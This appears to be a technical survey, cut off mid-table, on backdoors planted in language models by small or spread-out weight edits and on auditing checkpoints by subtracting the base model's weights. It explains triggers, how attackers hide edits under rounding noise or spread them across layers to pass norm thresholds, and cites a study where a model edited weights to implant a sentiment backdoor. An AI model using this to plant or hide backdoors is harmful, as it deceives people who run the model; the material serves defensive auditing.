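# Backdoors implanted in language models by small or spread-out weight changes, and whether measuring the change can catch them

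## Background: backdoored checkpoints and the size of a weight change

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger, which is a particular word, phrase or topic. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. An attacker can plant a backdoor by training the model on doctored examples or by directly rewriting some of its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does.

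The risk falls on people who run models that somebody else has modified. Several AI companies publish their models' weights, and third parties fine-tune these models, training them further on a smaller set of examples. Many of the adapted models are posted on public hubs. Düzgün scanned 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face alone (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). Other teams pay a contractor for a fine-tuned model or receive regular updates from a supplier (Bulut, *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, 2026).

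In each case, the recipient gets a checkpoint, a saved file of all of a model's weights. Often the recipient also has the base model, the trusted original from which the distributor claims to have made the checkpoint. Subtracting one from the other shows which weights differ and by how much. Whether a tiny difference means the checkpoint is safe depends on how small a change can implant a working backdoor and how large harmless changes usually are.

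### Backdoors and triggers

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a harmless example. A small model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. Khilar then put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of a fraction of the training questions and changed their answers to agree with the user. The resulting model still answers Lima to the plain question, but answers Quito when the question begins with "Quartz ledger:".

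Attack success rate and clean accuracy describe how well such a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, which here means repeating the user's wrong suggestion. In a working backdoor it is close to 1. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. It was about 0.88 for Khilar's models, and a stealthy backdoor does not change it. An attack that ruins clean accuracy is of little use, because the owner would notice.

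Triggers can be ordinary text as well as odd phrases. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists triggers including the meaningless word "cf", an innocuous sentence about having watched a film, a change of punctuation, and a question phrased in mock-Elizabethan English. A topic can also be a trigger. This variety is one reason testing rarely finds a backdoor. A test reveals the behaviour only if the input happens to contain the trigger, and the number of possible triggers is enormous. The tokenizer of Khilar's model, which cuts text into units called tokens, splits "Quartz ledger:" into four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152. There are about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of four such tokens. The weights, however, are the same whatever the input, and Bulut argues that someone who does not know the trigger might therefore be able to see the part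 of them that produces the unwanted effect.

### What the attacker and the auditor have

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by their access. Some can only slip samples into a training set or upload data to a company's fine-tuning service. Some publish an adapter, a small set of extra matrices that users attach to a model they already have. The attackers with the most freedom can read and rewrite the model's weights. Anyone who publishes a complete tampered checkpoint has this access, and chooses the trigger, the behaviour and the weights to change. An adaptive attacker also knows which detector the auditor will use and shapes the edit to pass it.

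The auditor has the weights of both models. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, assume that the auditor knows neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour and has never seen the poisoned data, as is usual with a downloaded model. Khilar's method also requires benign fine-tunes, which are copies of the same base model trained further without a backdoor. Five are enough to show what an ordinary change looks like. Bulut assumes that the recipient has the computing power to produce such fine-tunes.

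A comparison of weights will miss some attacks however well the auditor does it. A backdoor that was already in the base model cancels out in the subtraction, which is why Petrowitsch and colleagues assume a benign base. The comparison also doesn't cover the rest of the download. The five malicious models that Düzgün found carried their malicious content either in the model file, outside the weights, or in the chat template, which the software uses to format every prompt.

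### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by comparing the vector with a stored vector for that token, then outputs a token with a high score. Gemma 3 270M, the small Google model in Bulut's main experiments, has 18 layers and a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens.

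Every layer contains an attention module and a feed-forward module, also called the MLP. The attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, so that the vector for one word can reflect the words before it. The feed-forward module then processes each position separately. Both modules mainly multiply vectors by weight matrices, which hold most of the numbers in a checkpoint.

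The feed-forward module is worth a closer look because many backdoor edits change it. Its input matrix multiplies the residual vector and produces a longer list of numbers, one for each hidden neuron. A simple nonlinear function then suppresses some of these numbers and lets others through. The output matrix converts the list back into a vector of the original length, which the module adds to the residual stream. A neuron therefore has a row of weights in the input matrix, which determines what it responds to, and a column in the output matrix, which determines what it adds when it is active. (Many recent models have two input matrices instead of one, and then each neuron has a row in both.)

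### Measuring the weight difference

The weight difference is the suspect checkpoint's weights minus the base model's, matrix by matrix:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

There is no single way to express the size of ΔW. The following measures are in common use.

- The changed-weight count, written ℓ0, is the number of weights that differ at all.
- The Frobenius norm, also called the ℓ2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, √(Σ ΔWᵢⱼ²). It is the ordinary length of ΔW treated as one long vector.
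- The largest-entry norm, written ℓ∞, is the largest absolute change to any single weight.
- The spectral norm is the largest factor by which ΔW can stretch a vector, the maximum of ‖ΔW x‖ / ‖x‖ over all inputs x.
- A relative norm is the norm of the weight difference divided by the same norm of the base weights. A relative Frobenius norm of 1% means that the change is a hundredth as long as the weights it changes.

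Two changes can be the same size by one of these measures and very different by another. In a model with 7 billion weights, changing every weight by 0.0001 gives a Frobenius norm of 0.0001 × √7,000,000,000, or about 8.4. Changing only one weight, by 8.4, gives about the same norm.

| Measure | All 7 billion weights change by 0.0001 | One million weights change by 0.0084 | One weight changes by 8.4 |
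|---|---|---|---|
| Changed-weight count (ℓ0) | 7,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Frobenius norm (ℓ2) | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Largest-entry norm (ℓ∞) | 0.0001 | 0.0084 | 8.4 |

To compute a relative norm, the auditor must also choose whether to divide by the norm of the whole model or to go matrix by matrix. If the weights have a typical size of 0.02, the whole model has a norm of about 1,670, and all three edits in the table have a relative norm of 0.5%. A single matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has a norm of about 82, so the change of 8.4 to one weight is 10% of that matrix's norm, while the change to all weights is still 0.5% in every matrix.

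The spectral norm depends on whether the changes reinforce one another or cancel. If every entry of that same matrix moves up or down by 0.0001, the first three measures are the same whatever the signs, and the Frobenius norm is 0.41. If all the entries move up, the changes reinforce one another for some inputs, and the spectral norm is also 0.41. If the signs are random, the changes largely cancel for every input, and the spectral norm is only about 0.013.

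The number of changed weights and the relative norm of the change also rank real backdoors differently. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a language model edited the weights of three small models so that they called a positive review negative when a section sign followed it. The edit to SmolLM3-3B changed 22.47 million weights, nearly all of one matrix, but the relative norm of the change to that matrix was only 0.54%. An edit to Llama-3.2-1B changed only 6,144 weights, but the relative norm for the most affected matrix was 8.58%. Both had an attack success rate of at least 99.8% on the kind of review used during editing. An auditor who rejects any matrix that has changed by more than 1% would catch the Llama edit and miss the SmolLM3 edit, while a limit of one million changed weights would do the reverse. The size of the change also depends on whether it is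 divided by the norm of the matrix or of the whole model. That Llama matrix holds about 17 million of the model's 1.24 billion weights, so if weights were of similar size throughout, a change of 8.58% relative to the matrix's norm would be roughly 1% relative to the model's.

A large weight difference can leave a model's behaviour unchanged. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the order of the hidden neurons is arbitrary. Shuffling the neurons of a feed-forward module, moving the input rows and output columns together, gives a model that computes the same thing. But subtracting one model's weights from the other's then compares each row with an unrelated one, and the relative norm of the difference can be around 140%.

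Three terms describe how an attacker distributes a change. A norm-bounded edit keeps one of the change's norms under an explicit limit. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, defines the attacker's problem as finding the weight change Δθ that best produces the target behaviour, subject to ‖Δθ‖ < ε. A diffuse edit spreads the change across many layers and modules, so each changes only a little. A concentrated edit changes only a few weights, rows or neurons. The terms overlap, since a norm-bounded edit can be diffuse or concentrated, depending on the norm. A limit on the largest entry lets the attacker change every weight slightly, and across 7 billion weights even a limit of 0.0001 allows a Frobenius norm of 8.4. A limit on the number of changed weights does not restrict the size of each change. The SmolLM3 edit is not clearly diffuse or concentrated, as it is dense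 within one matrix and absent from all the others.

### Why an attacker might want a small change

One reason to keep weight changes small is to make them look like rounding. Computers store weights with limited precision, so converting a model between formats shifts many of them slightly. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for published models, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.0001 to a weight of that size is smaller than one step. Coarser formats leave room for larger changes. Many people run quantised models, in which each weight takes only a few bits, and the same quantisation recipe can give slightly different files on different machines. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured how much tampering this variation could hide. When they scattered one-step changes evenly over a model, their statistics could miss changes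 to up to about 0.2% of the weights, and more if the auditor had to allow for a wider range of machines.

A backdoor is easier to hide in a checkpoint that is openly a fine-tune. The recipient expects the weights to differ from the base, possibly all of them, and most of the difference comes from the advertised task. The weight change that adds the backdoor then only has to be small compared with the change from that task.

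The attacker also wants to preserve clean behaviour, which Li and colleagues list among the usual aims of an attack. Changing a matrix by ΔW changes its output on an input x by ΔW x, a vector whose length is at most the spectral norm of ΔW times the length of x. Keeping the change small therefore limits the disturbance on every input, including the ones the owner will test. The edit must still have a strong effect on triggered inputs, and experiments with norm-bounded training have produced such edits. Changing few parameters can also preserve clean behaviour. Tanveer changed about 0.0002% of the 2.78 billion parameters in Microsoft's Phi-2, and on eight reference prompts the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position checked. Tanveer cautions that a small modification is not necessarily undetectable.

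### Checksums and signatures

Software distributors have long used checksums to detect tampering. A checksum such as SHA-256 condenses a file into a short string, the digest. Two files with the same digest are, for all practical purposes, identical, while files that differ by even one bit have digests that look unrelated. Comparing digests therefore can't show how large a difference is or whether it is harmful. Any fine-tune, backdoored or not, has a different digest from its base model.

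Comparing the checkpoint with a digest from its distributor has another weakness. *Caleta* (2026), which describes a system for running models locally, points out that the comparison is only as reliable as the way the recipient obtained the digest. An attacker who uploads a backdoored checkpoint can publish its correct digest alongside it.

Digital signatures help users verify who distributed a model. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which the publisher lists the digest of every file in a model and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the files come from that publisher and have not changed since they were signed. This protects against impostors. Google (2023) cited PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which a security company uploaded an altered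 model under a name resembling the original developer's. Such a model would either fail the signature check or be traceable to whoever signed it. The chip maker NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), checking the signature on download is still a manual step.

None of this concerns what the weights do. Liu and Tsai note that a dishonest party who quantises a model can put a valid signature on a backdoored copy. They propose repeating the conversion from the signed original and checking that the result is identical, bit for bit. But none of the 198 popular quantised-model repositories they examined recorded enough about how its file was made for an outsider to do this from the record alone.

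Checksums and signatures are most useful to the auditor for confirming that the copy of the base model they subtract is the one its developer released. If it is not, ΔW will combine the supplier's changes with the differences between the two copies of the base, and its size will be a poor measure of what the supplier changed.

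## Measuring the difference and learning how large an innocent one is

Ordinary mistakes in subtracting one checkpoint from another can make nearly identical models look very different, or produce a believable figure that is wrong. The safest order is to find the right base, match the tensors, convert both files to the same number format, subtract, and then compute norms. The result needs to be compared with the changes made by benign fine-tuning, which can be about a hundredth of a percent of the weights' norm or as large as the weights themselves.

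### Finding the right base

A model's name alone does not identify which file to subtract, because developers sometimes replace files under the same name, and some publish mid-training snapshots as separate revisions. To check quickly whether one checkpoint descends from another, the auditor can treat each set of weights as one long vector and compute the cosine between the two. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

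Altaf (2026) ran this test on thirteen pairs of released models in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. The cosine was at least 0.99 for all seven pairs of a base model and its instruction-following version, but 0.20 to 0.60 for models specialised in code or mathematics, whose developers had trained them on far more data.

The test showed that the main revision of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, was the wrong base for the checkpoint released after supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers. The two had a cosine of 0.00 across all 112 matrices. Altaf found a mid-training snapshot that matched the checkpoint with a cosine of 0.995 and used it as the base instead.

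If two sets of weights have the same norm and a cosine of c, the relative norm of their difference is √(2 − 2c). Unrelated weights therefore differ by about 141%, and a difference near that size in every matrix usually means the auditor subtracted the wrong base. A cosine of 0.995 gives 10%, close to the 9.8% that Altaf measured for the OLMo fine-tune. Subtracting a neighbouring revision is a harder mistake to notice. Snapshots from two other mid-training runs had a cosine of 0.991 with the same fine-tune, or a difference of about 13%. An auditor who subtracted one of those would get a believable answer that was a third too large. An auditor can guard against this by trying every published revision and keeping the one closest to the suspect.

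### Matching the tensors

A checkpoint is a collection of named arrays called tensors, most of which are weight matrices. The auditor pairs the tensors that have the same name and shape, then lists any left over. Leftover tensors often have an innocent explanation. GPT-2, one of the models Khilar tested, stores its matrices transposed, with rows and columns swapped, and packs three attention matrices into one. A converted copy may store those three separately and swap the rows and columns back. The auditor can normally tell from the shapes, but a square matrix has the same shape when transposed, so it still gets paired with its counterpart. The measured difference is then about 141%, while neighbouring matrices look normal.

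The embedding matrix, which holds one vector per token, needs particular care. If a fine-tuner adds tokens, for example to mark the turns of a chat, the matrix gains rows. The auditor can subtract the rows that both models have, but must examine the new rows separately because they have no counterpart in the base. Some models, including Qwen2.5-0.5B, have tied embeddings, which means they use the same matrix to read tokens and to score them at the output. One model's file may list this matrix once and the other's twice, and a script that counts both copies will get the overall norm wrong. If the suspect's two copies differ, somebody has changed one without the other.

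Some fine-tunes come as adapters. LoRA, a cheap and popular method, leaves each original matrix alone and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product the software adds to it. *Memorization* (2025) rebuilds the full update to each matrix as

ΔW = (α / r) · B A

where r is the rank, the number of columns in B, and α is a scaling factor from the adapter's settings. Leaving out α/r gives a norm that is wrong by that factor. If the distributor has already merged the update into the weights, the checkpoint looks like any other and most of its weights may differ from the base. Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, found that clean LoRA training changed 69.16% of a small Qwen model's weights, against more than 99.99% for clean full fine-tuning.

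Reordered units are the last thing to rule out. They can be hidden neurons or parts of the attention modules. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, shuffled a model's attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module. They also rotated the value and output matrices so that the rotations cancelled. Neither operation changes the model's output. A figure near 141% in some matrices and near zero in the rest is the sign of such a change.

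The auditor can compare each matrix's singular values with the base model's. These are the matrix's stretch factors, and the largest is the spectral norm. Shuffles and rotations leave them unchanged, apart from rounding. The auditor can then undo a shuffle by pairing each row with the base row it most resembles. A shuffle can be innocent, since some format converters reorder the rows of attention matrices, but training does not reorder rows.

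### Using the same number format

If one file holds 32-bit weights and the other holds the same weights rounded to bfloat16, subtracting them gives a relative norm of roughly 0.15%, even though no training has taken place. That is more than the 0.06% to 0.11% that Khilar measured for complete benign fine-tunes. Rounding the 32-bit file to bfloat16 first removes this difference. The auditor then converts both files to 32 bits, which loses nothing, and subtracts and sums at that precision.

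Quantised files are a bigger problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b comes in a 4-bit format, and Tanveer converted it to bfloat16 before working on it, which does not restore the precision lost in quantisation. If the steps between 4-bit values are a quarter of the size of a typical weight, rounding alone gives a relative norm of about 7%, enough to hide the changes made by many real fine-tunes. The auditor can quantise the base in the same way and compare the two quantised files, but Liu and Tsai found that distributors rarely record enough detail to repeat the process exactly. Comparing the unquantised checkpoint is much better, if the supplier can provide it.

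### Subtracting and reporting

The auditor subtracts each pair of matrices and computes the relative Frobenius norm. For a layer or the whole model, the auditor takes the square root of the sum of the matrices' squared norms, once for the differences and once for the base, and divides the first result by the second. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the change in each layer this way, but includes only the four attention matrices. An audit should also include the feed-forward matrices, the embeddings and the small normalisation tensors.

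The report should also give the share of weights that changed, which depends on what counts as a change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues object that a fixed tolerance ignores the size of the weight. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 moves by about 134 bfloat16 steps (at the spacing near 0.000001) but still counts as unchanged. They use a relative tolerance of 0.1%, which for bfloat16 files amounts to checking whether the two stored values are identical.

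### How large benign changes are

Khilar's figures come from short training on a narrow task. The clean models, which have at most half a billion parameters, were trained for about 1,000 steps, covering 1,368 examples about capital cities six times. Commercial post-training is much more extensive, and the weights of Altaf's released models changed much more.

Two other sources cover larger models. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports a relative gap ratio between the weights before and after training, for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, measured reinforcement learning on mathematics, once with all weights trainable and once with LoRA.

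| Training | Models | Change relative to base | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with LoRA | Qwen3-32B | 0.015% | Verma |
| Short full fine-tune on one task | Up to 0.5 billion parameters | 0.06–0.11% | Khilar |
| Reinforcement learning, all weights | Qwen3-14B | 0.10% | Verma |
| Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.14% for both | *Sparse but Critical* |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.35%, 0.94% | *Sparse but Critical* |
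| Preference and reinforcement-learning stages | OLMo 2 1B | Under 0.5% each | Altaf |
| Supervised fine-tuning | OLMo 2 1B | 9.8% | Altaf |
| All post-training, base to instruct | Seven pairs, 135 million to 8 billion parameters | 1–13% | Altaf |
| Code and mathematics specialists | 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters | About 100% | Altaf |

The largest of these benign changes is several thousand times the smallest, so an auditor will find a relative norm hard to interpret without knowing what training the supplier claims to have done. A change of 10% is unremarkable for a general instruction-tuned model but would be very odd for a brief LoRA fine-tune on customer emails.

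The norm is also a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed, because the effect of a weight change depends on its direction as well as its size. Altaf added random noise to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, making the noise in each matrix the same size as the real post-training update. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%, whereas the real update produces a working assistant that scores 64.5%. In Verma's 14-billion-parameter model, training that involved no attack changed the weights by only 0.10%, yet the model's score on a hard mathematics competition fell from 0.458 to 0.222 when it reasoned at length before answering.

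### Why reinforcement learning seems to leave most weights alone

Mukherjee and colleagues compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, which they define to include training on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread across nearly every matrix, in similar proportions. When they repeated two of the runs with all the other weights frozen, they got almost the same models. They concluded that reinforcement learning trains a small subnetwork.

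Later work attributes much of this sparsity to rounding. Using their stricter test, Zhu and colleagues found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, looked at single training steps. About 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient, but after rounding to bfloat16, about 99% had the same value as before the step. Rounding to bfloat16 loses changes much smaller than 1/256 of the weight. At a learning rate of 0.000003, Adam, the usual optimiser, moves each weight by at most about 0.000003 per step, so a weight of 0.02 would need about 20 such steps in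 the same direction before its bfloat16 value changed. Training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights in which these small changes add up, but a checkpoint published in bfloat16 contains only the changes that have crossed a rounding boundary.

A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. A bfloat16 weight must move by roughly 0.3% of its own size for the change to register. If training moves every weight by 0.1% of the typical weight's size, in line with Verma's result for the 14-billion-parameter model, only weights smaller than about a third of the typical size would show a change. In a bell-shaped distribution these are about a quarter of the total, so the other three-quarters would look untouched even though training had moved them. Zhu and colleagues counted 68% to 80% of weights unchanged in the reinforcement-trained Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

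They do not think rounding is the whole explanation, because separate runs from the same base tend to change the same weights. In one layer, the weights changed by five runs with different data and methods overlapped by 55% to 60%, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance. Rounding would produce some overlap, since small weights register a change most easily in every run. Either way, benign fine-tunes of the same base are a better guide to where changes normally fall than a random pattern.

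A large share of unchanged weights is not a reliable sign of reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised training on a model's own successful answers left 91.2% of weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. They think the main factor is how closely the training data resembles what the model would already write. Counts also vary between studies of the same model. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found only about 2% of weights unchanged in every Qwen3-14B variant it examined, including one trained by reinforcement learning, while Zhu and colleagues found 68.3% unchanged in a reinforcement-trained Qwen3-14B. Differences in the starting checkpoint, number format or definition of "changed" could explain this gap, so an auditor should record all three with the count.

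### Learning rate, training length and data

Learning rate has a strong effect on the norm, and in one experiment it mattered more than the length of training. Khilar retrained a block of GPT-2-medium's layers on clean data and compared the norm with that of an ordinary clean fine-tune. The norm was 0.49 of the ordinary value after one pass through the data and 0.86 after eight. Eight passes at a quarter of the learning rate gave only 0.25.

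This is roughly what Adam should produce. The size of each step is proportional to the learning rate, but successive steps partly cancel. If their directions were random, the distance from the base would grow only with the square root of the number of steps. Learning rate also helps explain why reinforcement learning produces small changes. Miahi and Belilovsky found that their reinforcement learning runs became unstable above a learning rate of about 0.000005, and supervised fine-tuning typically uses higher rates.

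Early in training, LoRA moves a model much less than full fine-tuning does, but the gap narrows as training continues. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), a full fine-tune had moved about 3,000 times as far from the base as a LoRA fine-tune after one step, and 250 times as far after 256 steps. The paper attributes the gap to the smaller set of directions in which LoRA can move. The gap was only about sevenfold between Verma's LoRA run and the full fine-tune, although those runs also differed in model size and training length.

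On an image-generation task, *DeLoRA* (2025) found that LoRA fine-tuning typically gave the best results between 1,000 and 1,400 steps, but the weights kept moving away from the base model after that. A careless supplier who trains for too long can therefore deliver a model with an unusually large weight difference that contains nothing malicious.

More data usually means more training steps and a larger change. The specialists in Altaf's comparison, which had the most training data, moved a distance about equal to the length of their own weights. Longer training also tends to leave fewer weights unchanged. Zhu and colleagues examined five models trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint. The two from the ProRL project, which trained for more than 3,000 steps, had 36% to 38% of their weights unchanged, compared with 46% to 54% for the other three. But the number of steps is not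 the only factor, since Mukherjee and colleagues found 86% of weights unchanged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero after more than 8,000 steps.

### Reading a table of relative norms

Verma's two runs show what a benign result looks like when the auditor breaks it down by type of tensor. The full fine-tune ran for 200 steps and the LoRA fine-tune for 100. (Verma prints a percent sign after the whole-model ratios, but they agree with the other rows only as plain ratios, and the table treats them that way.)

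| Tensors | Qwen3-14B, all weights trained | Qwen3-32B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.114% | 0.017% |
| Feed-forward | 0.106% | 0.015% |
| Output matrix | 0.046% | 0 |
| Token embeddings | 0.026% | 0 |
| Normalisation | 0.0005% | 0 |
| Whole model | 0.101% | 0.015% |

The tensors that should show zero change are the easiest to check. This LoRA setup cannot change the embeddings, the output matrix or the normalisation tensors, so they should match the base model exactly. If a supplier describes the same setup but the embeddings have changed, even by 0.01%, either the description is wrong or somebody has made another change. This check doesn't work for a full fine-tune, because training can change any tensor.

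In the full fine-tune, the attention and feed-forward matrices moved by similar amounts, and the embeddings by about a quarter as much. Averages like these can hide a single unusual matrix, so the auditor should also list the change in each tensor separately. If a model has 280 matrices of equal norm and each changes by 0.1%, the overall change is 0.1%. If one of them changes by 2% instead, the overall change rises only to about 0.16%, which is still ordinary for a benign fine-tune. The full list would show that matrix changing twenty times as much as the others.

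An uneven profile across layers is not suspicious in itself. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made most of its changes in the middle layers, while supervised fine-tuning also changed the output matrix substantially. Mukherjee and colleagues saw a more even spread across layers in the reinforcement-trained models they examined. The best comparison is a few benign fine-tunes of the same base model, made with the method, learning rate and amount of data that the supplier describes, and measured in the same number format.

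## How small a backdoor edit can be in theory

Some benign fine-tunes change a model's weights by only a few hundredths of a percent of their norm. A backdoor can hide among changes of that size only if an equally small edit can implant it. Linear algebra gives the exact size of the smallest such edit to a single weight matrix, and a rougher estimate for an edit spread over many matrices.

### One layer and one input

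Let W be a weight matrix and x the vector that enters it when the trigger is present. The matrix outputs Wx. Suppose the attacker needs this output to shift by a vector δ, which the later layers will turn into the unwanted behaviour. The edit must then satisfy

ΔW x = δ

Many matrices satisfy this equation, and the smallest can be found one row at a time. Row i of ΔW must have a dot product of δᵢ with x. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the row must be at least |δᵢ|/‖x‖ long. It is exactly that long when it points along x, because then none of the change goes into directions that x does not contain. Putting the rows together gives

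ΔW = δxᵀ / ‖x‖², with Frobenius norm ‖δ‖ / ‖x‖

For example, suppose a matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and every entry of x is about 1 in size, so x has length 64. If a shift of length 32 is enough to trigger the behaviour, the smallest edit has a norm of 32/64 = 0.5. If the base weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, the matrix has a norm of about 82, and the edit's norm is about 0.6% of that. The typical change to a single weight is 0.5/4,096, or about 0.00012, which is one bfloat16 step for a weight near 0.02.

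Such small changes are enough because they all push the output in the same direction. A random change with the same norm would shift the output by only about 0.5, 64 times less. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) found that training updates in released models also had larger effects than random changes of the same size. It measured the effect on next-token probabilities using KL divergence, which for small changes grows with the square of the shift. Preference training had moved the weights by only about 0.01% to 0.1% of their norm, but its effect was 378 to 22,570 times that of a random change. For supervised fine-tuning, the ratio was only about five. In the example above, the KL divergence ratio would be 64², or about 4,100.

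The relative norm also depends on the width of the matrix. With the same weight sizes and the same ratio of δ to x, the required change would be 2.4% for a matrix of width 1,024, instead of 0.6%. A size threshold chosen on a small model may therefore be too high to catch a backdoor in a large one.

### Limiting the largest entry

A limit on the largest-entry norm leads to a slightly different formula. If no weight may move by more than ε, one row can shift its output by at most ε‖x‖₁, where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of x's entries. Output i therefore requires

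ε ≥ |δᵢ| / ‖x‖₁

The smallest edit moves every weight in the row by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the matching entry of x. The output that needs the largest shift determines the limit for the whole matrix. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a formula for the more general problem, in which the attacker can also change only a limited number of weights.

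If the shift in the example is spread evenly over the 4,096 outputs, each output must move by 0.5, and the limit is 0.5/4,096, again about 0.00012. If the whole shift of 32 falls on one output, each weight in that row must move by 0.0078, although the Frobenius norm is still 0.5. *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (Garg, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) showed experimentally that training can produce backdoors under this kind of limit.

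### The price of preserving clean behaviour

The smallest edit also affects clean inputs that resemble x. If a clean input c has the same length as x and a cosine similarity of 0.9 with it, the edit shifts the output on c by 0.9δ. To keep the output on c unchanged, the attacker must also satisfy ΔW c = 0.

This makes the edit larger. The vector x is the sum of a part along c and a remainder x⊥ at right angles to c. The edit can't act on the first part without changing the output for c, so the remainder has to produce the whole shift δ, and the smallest possible norm becomes ‖δ‖/‖x⊥‖. If the cosine between x and c is 0.9, the remainder is √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44 times as long as x, and the edit's norm rises by a factor of about 2.3. In the example, the relative norm goes from 0.6% to 1.4%.

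With many clean inputs, x⊥ is the part of x that no linear combination of them can reproduce. If every pair of inputs has a cosine of 0.9 because they all share one direction, protecting a large number of clean inputs makes the edit about 3.2 times larger. If the clean inputs span every direction, x⊥ is zero, and the attacker has to accept some change in the model's behavior on clean inputs.

The similarity between inputs varies by model. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) found that the average cosine between random hidden states (the values of the residual vector at a given layer) was above 0.85 at middle depth in every model from five families, and at least 0.99 in some layers of OPT and Qwen3 models. A cosine of 0.99 with a single clean input would make the edit seven times as large. But *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension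 Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found averages of only about 0.2 between prompts in Llama and Mistral models, which would make the edit 2% larger, and about 0.8 in Pythia, which would make it 67% larger. These figures are only a rough guide to how much larger the edit must be, because a layer normalises and transforms the residual vector before it reaches most weight matrices.

The same trade-off appears in knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a model by rewriting its weights. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts each edit to directions that the inputs to be preserved do not use. It estimates those inputs from 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia. If the restriction is exact, the edit doesn't change the layer's output on the preserved inputs. Real inputs use almost every direction a little, so the method needs a threshold for which directions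 count as used.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that the default threshold protects only a few dozen directions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and that turning the protection off makes little difference. When they protected more directions, the model retained unrelated facts better, but the edits succeeded much less often. They explain that the protected directions also contain information the edit needs.

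This drawback applies to linear edits, which alter the internal representation of every input, as Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stealth edits to large language models*. An edit can avoid this by using the nonlinear function in a feed-forward module, because a hidden neuron that stays inactive on clean inputs adds almost nothing to the output for those inputs. Sutton and colleagues prove that how selective such a neuron is depends on the intrinsic dimension of the model's feature vectors, which is roughly the number of directions in which those vectors vary.

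### Spreading the edit over many layers

An attacker who edits several layers can make each change smaller. Every layer adds its output to the same residual stream, so L layers can each contribute a shift of δ/L and together produce δ. If x is equally long in every layer, each edit has a norm of ‖δ‖/(L‖x‖), which is L times smaller than before. Together, the L edits have a norm of

√L × ‖δ‖/(L‖x‖) = ‖δ‖/(√L ‖x‖)

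The total norm therefore falls by a factor of √L. The single-layer formula gives the same result if we treat the L matrices as one wide matrix whose input is L copies of x joined end to end, because that input has √L times the norm of x. The formula also shows that an equal split is best when the inputs have equal norms.

The next table applies this to the example with 16 layers. The rows for edits that preserve clean behaviour assume a cosine of 0.9 in every layer.

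| Edit | Typical change per weight | Relative norm in each edited matrix | Total norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.00012 | 0.61% | 0.50 |
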